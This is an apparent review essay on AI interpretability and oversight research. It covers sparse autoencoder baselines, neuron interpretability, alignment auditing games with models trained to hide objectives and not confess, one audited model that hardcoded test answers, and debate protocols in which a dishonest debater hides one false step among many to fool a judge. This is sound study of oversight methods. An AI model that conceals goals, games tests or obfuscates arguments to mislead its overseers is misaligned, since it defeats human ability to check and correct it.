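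The editing results from the other two layers are hardly a test, because the scores are close to what an edit that changes nothing would get. Such an edit scores 0 for altering the chosen fact and 1 for preserving the rest, which averages 0.5. In those layers the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the random ones between 0.48 and 0.52. One random SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, but still got 0.485 on editing.

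### How random were the baselines?

Training can still change a decoder direction substantially while keeping it within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. The trained direction can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any unit direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can raise a latent's cosine with almost any feature from about 0.02 to about 0.6.

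Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the sparse autoencoder must get its scores by combining nearly random directions. But the calculation is for an exact match, and a match of 0.6 may be enough for editing.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. At 0.90 the learned part can be at most 0.44, and at 0.95 at most 0.31. The editing score declined slowly, to 0.712 and 0.681, and then fell to 0.562 when the decoder was frozen. This suggests that a small amount of learning produces most of the gain over a frozen decoder. That is awkward for SAEs, since further training adds so little, but it also means that the editing score does respond to learned directions, although the paper had concluded that these can't be distinguished from random ones by editing performance alone.

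Probing shows no such pattern because probing and interpretability scores both depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and in the decoder baselines the encoder trained freely, so only the random encoder properly tests these two scores. Interpretability mostly passed, since its scores dropped with the random encoder. Probing did less well. A random encoder kept about 62% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing, because among 73,728 random latents a few will fit almost any concept by luck. Roger's random probes had shown the same problem in CCS.

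### The same standard for success and failure

No SAE researcher seems to have published a reply to Korznikov and colleagues. The obvious reply is to dispute the metric, as at least one proponent, Nanda, did in 2024, before the bad results. Korznikov and colleagues would mostly agree with that reply, since they write that their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Anyone who gives this reply must also give up the earlier successes that rested on the same scores, including much of the evidence that each new design improved on the last. If an interpretability score of 0.90 can't show that latents are real because a nearly random decoder gets 0.88, it couldn't show this in 2023 either. Some evidence is unaffected. The artificial data for Matryoshka SAEs had known features, and Korznikov and colleagues didn't run their random baselines on tests of absorption. The comparisons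 with linear probes and prompts also still hold, because they measured SAEs against other methods on a task instead of grading them alone, but SAEs lost most of those comparisons.

The limits of these scores apply to critics' arguments too, and Korznikov and colleagues overlook this once. On Gemma, TopK SAEs with random parts scored close to trained TopK SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the artificial data. That doesn't follow if the scores can't establish whether an SAE has recovered the true features. TopK could have recovered many of Gemma's features or very few and scored about the same.

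### Whether neurons need untangling

A different challenge concerns superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This hypothesis was the main reason for building SAEs instead of reading neurons directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for it. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the original example in an image model, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads the car feature back out of those neurons.

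Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons in a different model at about 1.7%. Better tools may explain much of the change, but Cammarata acknowledges at length that the new figure also depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

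Other groups have reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. Arora and Wu also led the AxBench paper. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. Across the paper's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

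Tom McGrath, who had questioned DeepMind's retreat from SAEs in 2025, co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. McGrath and his co-authors removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert modules of another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), is the most direct response so far. It applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. Even 21.5% is far more than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, and because the largest model has many more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many per word or word fragment as the smallest. The experiment tests only whether few neurons matter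 at a time, not whether each has one meaning.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, SAEs may still be useful. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several concepts for reasons other than superposition. Superposition can also occur when each neuron represents only one concept. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to that list, and a model has far more neurons than the list has entries. If most neurons represent one concept each, the list must hold more concept directions than dimensions, much as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The neurons would then provide a ready-made set of directions, and an SAE would have to improve on it to be worth training.

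Neuron-based methods still face the problems found with SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Tigges and colleagues report that a neuron's description predicts with 95% accuracy whether the neuron will be active, when tested against random text. They compared neurons with random directions in part of their analysis, and that comparison is as necessary for interpreting the 95% figure as it is for an SAE's score of 0.90.

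## Sparse autoencoders as tools for discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs do worse than linear probes at classifying text and worse than prompts at steering models. But they argue that both tasks start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, and that SAEs are good for a different use, finding concepts nobody thought to look for. They first made this argument in 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

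### Concepts as inputs and concepts as answers

Someone who asks whether a text mentions dogs, or who wants a model to be less sycophantic, has named the concept before using an SAE. The same is true of unlearning, in which researchers try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject such as biosecurity, and where SAEs have also done badly. But someone who asks what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents internally while it adds two numbers, is looking for concepts they haven't yet identified.

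Peng and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the information an SAE loses and partly to the training that makes models follow prompts. They add that there are many good ways to act on a concept once someone has named it, but few ways to find candidate concepts.

They also explain why a faulty latent does less harm when SAEs are used for discovery. The "living room" latent that ignored French text made a bad classifier, but it could still have given a researcher a useful idea. The researcher could read its description, ask a language model to mark every text that mentions a living room, in any language, and then test whether those marks predict anything, without using the latent's own activations. This argument works for false leads, because the later test catches them, but not for concepts for which the SAE has no latent, because those never become candidates for testing.

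One of their two main examples comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on how a model produces its answers, which used a close relative of SAEs. A model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active when the first line ended, so the model had apparently planned the rhyme, which nobody could have learned from the finished poem. Experiments that altered the model's activations supported this conclusion.

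### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

The other example, HypotheSAEs, has more quantitative evidence. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The researcher trains a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on text embeddings, each a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises a whole text. A regression then picks the latents that best predict some outcome, such as clicks. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a chosen latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. Each description is a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

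A latent can predict the outcome even if its description doesn't, so Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much the description can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a feature. For a latent Z and its description D,

S(D) ≥ S(Z) − (1 − m) / q

where m is the smaller of two shares (how often the description fits when the latent is active, and how often the latent is active when the description fits) and q is the share of texts without the feature, again taking the smaller of the two values. Suppose a latent separates outcomes by 0.25, m is 0.9 and q is 0.95. The description must then separate them by at least 0.25 − 0.105, or about 0.145. If m were 0.7, the loss could exceed 0.3 and the formula would guarantee nothing. The largest difference they found for a headline hypothesis was 0.26, so the limit is useful only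 for very accurate descriptions, and the real evidence is how the descriptions did on new texts.

They used three datasets: pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy showed to random readers, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. A hypothesis counted if it still predicted the outcome on new texts, at a strict significance level, in a regression that included the other 19.

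| Method | Source of candidates | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE latents | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | A small network trained on the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model reading labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs therefore had 45 successes out of 60, and its closest rival had 24. But a method does better on this count if its hypotheses don't overlap, and the gap in predictive power was much smaller. When each method's 20 hypotheses about headlines were used together, HypotheSAEs got a ranking score of 0.69 and HypoGeniC got 0.65. On Yelp, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better. Movva and colleagues reply that its best Yelp hypotheses, such as disappointment with the meal, almost restate the rating. That's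 a reasonable answer, because someone looking for new ideas wants variety.

Movva and colleagues gave the rival methods an advantage by allowing them up to 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs. But HypoGeniC proposed its hypotheses with its default model, GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write descriptions.

Some of the findings were also new. In an earlier study of the same headlines, marketing researchers had used a language model to propose five hypotheses, and these gave a ranking score of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. Peng and colleagues report that choosing entries directly from the embeddings, without an SAE, worked less well, so the SAE contributes something. An SAE with random parts, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, would be a stricter control.

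Other researchers have adopted the idea. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can control for other variables, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for telltale features of AI-written text. Both papers examine texts, which is far from the original purpose of SAEs in alignment, to examine the inner workings of a model that someone is worried about.

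### Against a language model that just reads the text

The same technique can also be applied to text written by AI models. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran several models' answers through a single "reader" model with an SAE and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers than on the others'. They found, for instance, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. As a baseline, they had a language model describe the differences between pairs of answers, then summarised or grouped the descriptions. The SAE found properties whose frequency differed more between models, and the baseline cost two to eight times as much.

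In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, but the language model found them only some of the time, and shuffling the texts could make it miss them.

Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, two members of the DeepMind team that had stepped back from SAEs, helped write that favourable paper. Two months later, Nanda and his former DeepMind teammate Arthur Conmy helped write a less favourable one. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved both methods and compared them again on 1,000 real user prompts, with 500 more for testing.

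They also objected to ranking methods by differences in frequency, because this mixes up how often a hypothesis applies with how often it is right. Suppose one hypothesis applies to 10% of prompts and always picks the correct model, while another applies to every prompt but picks the correct model only 55% of the time. Both give a difference of 10 percentage points. Kempf and colleagues therefore measured the two separately, and had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was.

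The two methods were about equal in accuracy, frequency and interest. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract than the SAE method's, and the data used to generate them usually supported more of them. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer one used more tables, which a direct count confirmed (13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%). But the language model described the tables as a way to organise information, while the SAE method reported an increase in pipe and hyphen characters. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method was better at detecting small details such as mathematical notation.

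This removes much of the quality advantage that Jiang and colleagues reported. Kempf and colleagues did not measure cost, so the cost advantage remains, which matters to anyone with millions of texts to search.

DeepMind used SAEs to discover the question-mark giveaway in its prompts, but Smith and colleagues point out that Kantamneni and colleagues had already caught similar flaws in datasets with a simpler tool, an ordinary linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the probe over a large body of general text and read the passages that scored highest. If those passages are all questions, the probe has probably learned to detect questions. The DeepMind team still doubted that it would have noticed the flaw if it had used only probes and hadn't read through the data. Even so, this example shows only that SAEs were a convenient way to find the problem, not that they were necessary.

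### Looking for a model's hidden goal

For alignment, the most important unknown concept is a goal that a model conceals. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Sam Marks trained a model to have a hidden objective and to avoid revealing it, then challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, which was encouraging for auditing. But four teams are too few to show which tools helped teams succeed, and nobody can repeat the exercise after learning the answer.

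Anthropic then had AI agents play the game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. Anthropic warned that it had also used this game to develop the agents, so these success rates may not carry over to other models.

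In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), again including Marks, ran a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or flattery of the user. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, using one additional tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

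The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which did not examine the model's internals, raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write varied opening texts, which the audited model continued outside its usual chat format. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

The SAE did help in one case. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. On one of them, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts without additional tools and in 8 with the SAE. The latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about those. However, the agent succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two tools that used only the model's text, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

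A defender of SAEs could blame the agent. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers, the SAE surfaced a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves describe a gap between tools that reveal useful evidence and agents that use it. The SAE tool also read activations from only 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour that appears in special circumstances may not show up in them, but activation oracles also worked from 50 generic prompts and did better. A stronger agent might get more out of an SAE, but it might also get more out of the rival tools.

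### Use in developers' own audits

AI companies have kept using SAEs to investigate their models. OpenAI used one to study why narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave much more broadly, and found a latent in GPT-4o for a "misaligned persona". Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the researchers first found the latents whose activity differed most before and after the harmful fine-tuning. This fits the distinction between known and unknown concepts well, because the researchers knew that the model misbehaved and wanted to learn what had changed inside it. Anthropic tried SAE latents, along with other tools, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

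Companies' use of a tool doesn't show how much it adds. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this on behaviour that nobody had planted, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, an Anthropic paper co-authored by Marks and Subhash Kantamneni. An AI agent collected odd responses, such as a coding error, and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The second agent did no better with an SAE than without one. Activation oracles and a third tool that reads activations didn't help either, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

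The tools often described both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but both were usually already visible in the conversation. The tools almost never showed whether one caused the other.

Peng and colleagues could fairly object that the second agent was given a hypothesis, so the experiment tested checking an idea rather than finding one. The result still matters for audits. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, don't compare the tool's findings with what someone would learn from the conversation alone. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much the SAE contributed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive, though they still value the tools as evidence about a model's internal states.

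### Was the distinction drawn to fit the results?

Peng and colleagues divided the tasks after the negative results of early 2025 were known, putting the failures in one group and the successes in another, and they described only two of the successes in detail. With so few cases, other ways of dividing them fit equally well. For example, the failures came from large studies designed to compare SAEs with baselines, while the two successes came from researchers presenting their own methods. If that difference explains the results, the advantage in discovery should shrink once other people improve the baselines, which is roughly what happened between Jiang and colleagues' paper and Kempf and colleagues'.

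An earlier description of SAE research by some of the same researchers strengthens the objection. When Movva and colleagues presented HypotheSAEs in February 2025, they wrote that earlier SAE research was mainly motivated by understanding models' internals, and they gave steering as the reason interpretable latents were useful. Steering is now on the list of things SAEs should not be used for.

The best answer is that researchers valued exploration well before anyone needed it as a defence. SAE researchers in 2023 started without a list of concepts and found ones such as Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. HypotheSAEs also appeared before the DeepMind post. Smith and colleagues, while reporting negative results for SAEs, wrote that the chance to discover unexpected features was one reason people expected such methods to help with safety. They also mentioned auditing and hypothesis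 generation as "signs of life". Because they had no need to defend SAEs, their view is stronger evidence here than a proponent's would be.

Exploration was a stated aim of SAE research before the failures, but nobody had said that SAEs should be used only for exploration. Anthropic, for example, hoped to adjust latents for deception, a concept people can already name. Limiting SAEs to the discovery of unknown concepts is a fair proposal for future work, but it doesn't follow that the earlier tests judged SAEs on something they were never meant to do.

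The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones is also less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. Jiang and colleagues had users describe a property, such as a tone, and used SAE latents to retrieve texts that had it. The SAEs matched or beat the baselines, even though the user supplied the concept. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may yet make SAEs competitive on such tasks.

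### What would refute the new claim

Peng and colleagues say that SAEs have a "comparative advantage" at discovery. In economics, a country can have a comparative advantage in wine even if its neighbour makes everything better, including wine. In that sense, the claim would be almost impossible to refute and of little use to someone choosing a tool. But they also make a testable claim, that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts. This would be wrong if other methods with a similar budget regularly found as many true and useful things that nobody had specified in advance.

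Researchers have looked for that result, and several of them had built or defended SAEs. So far the answer depends on the task. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, SAEs did better than the methods available in early 2025 at proposing hypotheses about labelled texts, at a very low cost. SAEs did about as well as a language model at describing how two models' answers differ, and worse than several tools at uncovering planted behaviour. Language models have improved a great deal since Movva and colleagues ran their comparison, so it needs to be repeated with current ones. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to search real conversations for unknown problems, and this approach would be an obvious method to include.

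SAEs should have their best chance where a model's text reveals nothing. Kempf and colleagues tested a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither of their methods detected this, because the assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers, and the SAE was applied to a different model's activations on those answers. They thought that someone with access to the original model's activations might have found it. If an SAE found such an assumption where activation oracles and careful questioning failed, that would be much better evidence for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts than another list of interesting latents.

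## Obfuscated arguments in human debates and the redesigned rules

With CCS and SAEs, researchers couldn't be sure what they were reading from a model's activations. Debate avoids that problem because the judge looks only at what two competing AI systems say. But it relies on the honest debater being able to show where the other is wrong, and in 2020 two supporters of debate reported that the honest debater often can't.

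### Why lying was supposed to be harder

In the shortest kind of debate, one debater makes a statement x, the other replies with y, and the judge H decides. If both play perfectly, the first debater wins exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = yes

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and Irving and colleagues proved that with enough turns this covers every question in PSPACE.

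A liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent needs to find only one mistake. In the example of the miscounted primes, the opponent exposed the mistake by repeatedly picking the half of the range where the count was wrong.

This works only if the opponent knows which half is wrong. The proof ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues listed this assumption among the gaps in their theory, along with the assumption that the judge never makes mistakes.

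The first test of debate by its proponents went well. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, committed to different readings of it, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. People who informally debated whether a photo hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog also found it very hard to lie. But these games were small and gave neither side much opportunity to hide a mistake.

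### People debating physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate on harder material. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work in *Writeup*, and Irving was also on the team. People stood in for the AI systems. One debater defended the right answer to a question from the book *Thinking Physics*, and the other defended a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges who didn't know the physics to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

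In the first debates, which were in free text, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could talk to the debaters did not decide reliably. The team then gave up its plan for statistical comparisons. Instead, it ran debates, looked for whatever trick the dishonest side had used to win, and changed the rules to stop it. This is a quick way to find faults, but as a result the published evidence is mostly examples.

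Dishonest debaters' most common trick was to evade questions by pretending not to understand them or by answering with questions of their own. The team responded by requiring each debater to make a few short claims and object to the other's. The next round then covered a single disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

Forcing debaters to focus on one claim exposed a second trick, which was to use a term ambiguously. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater could take "the iceberg" to mean only the ice if the opponent attacked the first half of the argument, and to include the air if the opponent attacked the second. Each half was defensible on its own reading, and the opponent could not explain the switch to a judge in a few hundred characters.

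The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so a dishonest debater must either keep to one meaning, which exposes the false part of the argument, or give contradictory answers that the other side can quote. AI systems are easy to copy, but for human debaters the team proposed questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

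The team later adopted a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who just rewards the better guess will side with the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The team also began deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic, because some debaters had kept returning to the same question to use up time.

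### One false step in a hundred

None of these rules stopped the trick that Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (December 2020) and called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose the dishonest debater presents an argument with a hundred steps, exactly one of which is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being false. If the judge checks one step, it will be true 99 times out of 100, and the argument will look sound.

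The judge can't simply distrust such arguments, because the honest side may also present a hundred steps, all of them true. The dishonest side may then reply that one of them must be false, though it can't say which. The judge sees much the same thing in both debates.

An early version of this problem came up when Barnes argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was fairly sure that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. An argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, gave a different answer, and Barnes could not find the mistake in it.

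Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe for constructing such arguments. To defend a false claim F, pick a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

1. A
2. If A, then F

Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second is true because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The debater can then split both statements the same way, using new claims. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, one of them false, and an opponent who can't tell whether the chosen claims are true can only guess which one it is.

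The team reported that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, they answered that they had not tested this systematically. So there is good evidence that their own debaters were stuck, but weaker evidence that any equally capable expert would be.

Barnes and Christiano dropped the original claim and wrote that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". If debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust essentially only conclusions that the debaters could prove in full with that power. In complexity theory, this reduces the reach of debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions whose answers have a written proof that a judge can check quickly with some randomness. They thought the loss mattered in practice because experts can often be 90% sure of something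 without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras looked for rules that let an honest debater with limited computing power win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In their simplest protocol with cross-examination, the first debater writes out the whole argument, the second points to one step as false, and the judge checks that step. If the second debater can predict the human verdict on each step, it can find one false step among a hundred by going through them all, so the first debater cannot hide it.

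People don't always agree, so in another version the first debater states at each step how likely a human is to say yes. The debaters then draw an answer at random with that probability, and each supplies part of the randomness so that neither can rig the draw. The opponent may stop the debate at any step, and human raters then judge that step. If the first debater said that three quarters of raters would find a study flawed, and about three quarters do, the first debater wins.

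The number of human judgements this takes does not depend on the length of the argument. It grows with K², where K is a limit on how far errors can spread:

change in the final probability < K × largest change in any single judgement

In a chain of T steps where every step matters, K can be about as large as T, and the method then saves nothing. It helps only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked this theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. With the published constants, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. However, the theorem concerns how the number of judgements grows, and the Lean version uses different constants.

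The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring the debaters to produce the complete argument in steps that a human could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a key limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version spelled out for humans is too long for it to produce. In 2020, a reader of *Debate update* had suggested that both debaters write everything down first. The team replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. The 2023 theorem formalizes that option and has the same limit.

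### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to get rid of that limit. Their protocol gives the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely the answer is to be yes.
2. The prover breaks the question into subclaims. The estimator gives each one a probability, taking the answers to the earlier ones as given.
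3. The prover says whether the estimator's previous probability was too high or too low. The prover gains points if the subclaims bear this out and loses points if they don't.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 on it for higher stakes.
5. In the last round, the estimator's probability is compared with a human verdict.

The estimator never has to find the flaw. In the argument with one false step in a hundred, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a step at random and bets that 99% is too low. The prover gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so the average gain is

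0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

To do better, the prover would have to know something about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover's average gains small with comparable computing effort. They also proved that an honest prover who can answer every subclaim wins if a condition they call stability also holds. Stability means that if the probability of each subclaim changes by less than some small amount ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than ρ × ε, where ρ is a limit fixed in advance.

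When a true conclusion depends on a chain of a hundred true steps, a dishonest estimator can cast doubt on it by giving each step a 99% chance. The chance that all of them hold is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover has no large error to point to. A conclusion that needs only six of eleven independent pieces of evidence is far less sensitive to such small errors. If each piece has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that fewer than six hold is less than one in a billion.

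Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, an opponent who guesses where the flaw is would catch it about once in a million debates. Under the new rules, the number of debates needed grows as ρ raised to the number of rounds. If ρ is 2, six rounds would take about 64 debates, ignoring constant factors.

In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the original theorem and revised the stability condition. They thank Barnes for probing that condition.

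### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. It builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every stage, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure. The limit on the estimator's computing effort also includes a factor that quadruples with each added subclaim and reaches about a million for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

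A more basic objection is that the theorem solves only part of the problem. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Under the new rules, an honest argument in which every step matters can fail much as an obfuscated one does, even if both debaters know it is right. Rejecting both is safe, but a judge could have done that in 2020 by ignoring all long and delicate arguments. The new protocol improves on that policy because it can accept a long argument without anyone writing it out in full, provided the argument is stable.

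The safety guarantee also has a gap. It holds without stability, but one way to make an argument stable is to treat many pieces of evidence as votes, and those pieces must then be independent. The protocol doesn't check whether they are, so ten studies that all rely on the same faulty data would count as ten separate votes.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate and instead uses protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge without an opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned to competing debaters in 2023 because the best-known theorems about a single prover no longer hold when a computation has to consult human judgement. If other single-prover protocols can handle such consultations, they set a new baseline that debate has to outperform.

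### Progress or a smaller claim?

The 2023 theorem covers much less than the 2018 claim, but the claim was narrowed openly. Barnes and Christiano had publicly given up the larger claim three years earlier, and the original paper had named unlimited computing power as a gap. The 2025 theorem recovers some of the larger claim under a stated condition. It also separates questions where debate should work from those where it may not, which gives experimenters something to test. This is progress in theory, but whether it helps anyone supervise an AI system depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and no proof about debate can establish that.

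The physics debates of 2020 are a discouraging first sample of honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano published two alongside the dishonest ones, and one already had about 30 parts with less than half of it expanded. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the end points, and an error in any one of many parts could undermine the whole argument. These arguments look unstable, but nobody had formulated the stability condition yet, so the debaters had no reason to look for more stable ones.

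Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that the answer varies by subject. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, and for mathematics they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check. Scientific conclusions often rest on several studies, and researchers already test whether a conclusion holds up by leaving out one study at a time.

Debate could be tested in a similar way. Experts would write honest arguments for questions they can answer with confidence, and the experimenters would lower the probability of each step by a few percentage points to see whether the conclusion still holds. A second group of experts would write obfuscated arguments for wrong answers to the same questions. The assumption would gain support if most of the honest arguments still held and judges using the new rules accepted them much more often than the obfuscated ones. The questions would have to come from several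 fields, and someone outside the debate would have to check that the supporting evidence was independent.

Training would provide another sign, since according to the theory, the prover's average score should fall below a known level if the debaters can't find stable arguments they can defend. But this holds only against a good estimator, so a high score would be reassuring only if the experimenters had tried hard to train an estimator that could lower it.

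## Human judges and short debates on reading questions

The OpenAI team behind the physics debates gave up its plan for statistical comparisons. A group at New York University (NYU) measured how often judges correctly answered questions about short stories. Its two studies in 2022 found that arguments for opposing answers did not help judges. In 2023 the group tried longer debates and reported a success, which it soon defended against a critic who thought the result was negative.

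### One argument for each answer

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer to each question. They hired 14 experienced writers, who each argued for one of the two answers in up to 500 characters, using one to three excerpts from the story as support. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned $0.10 if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong, which gave writers good reason to make the wrong answers convincing.

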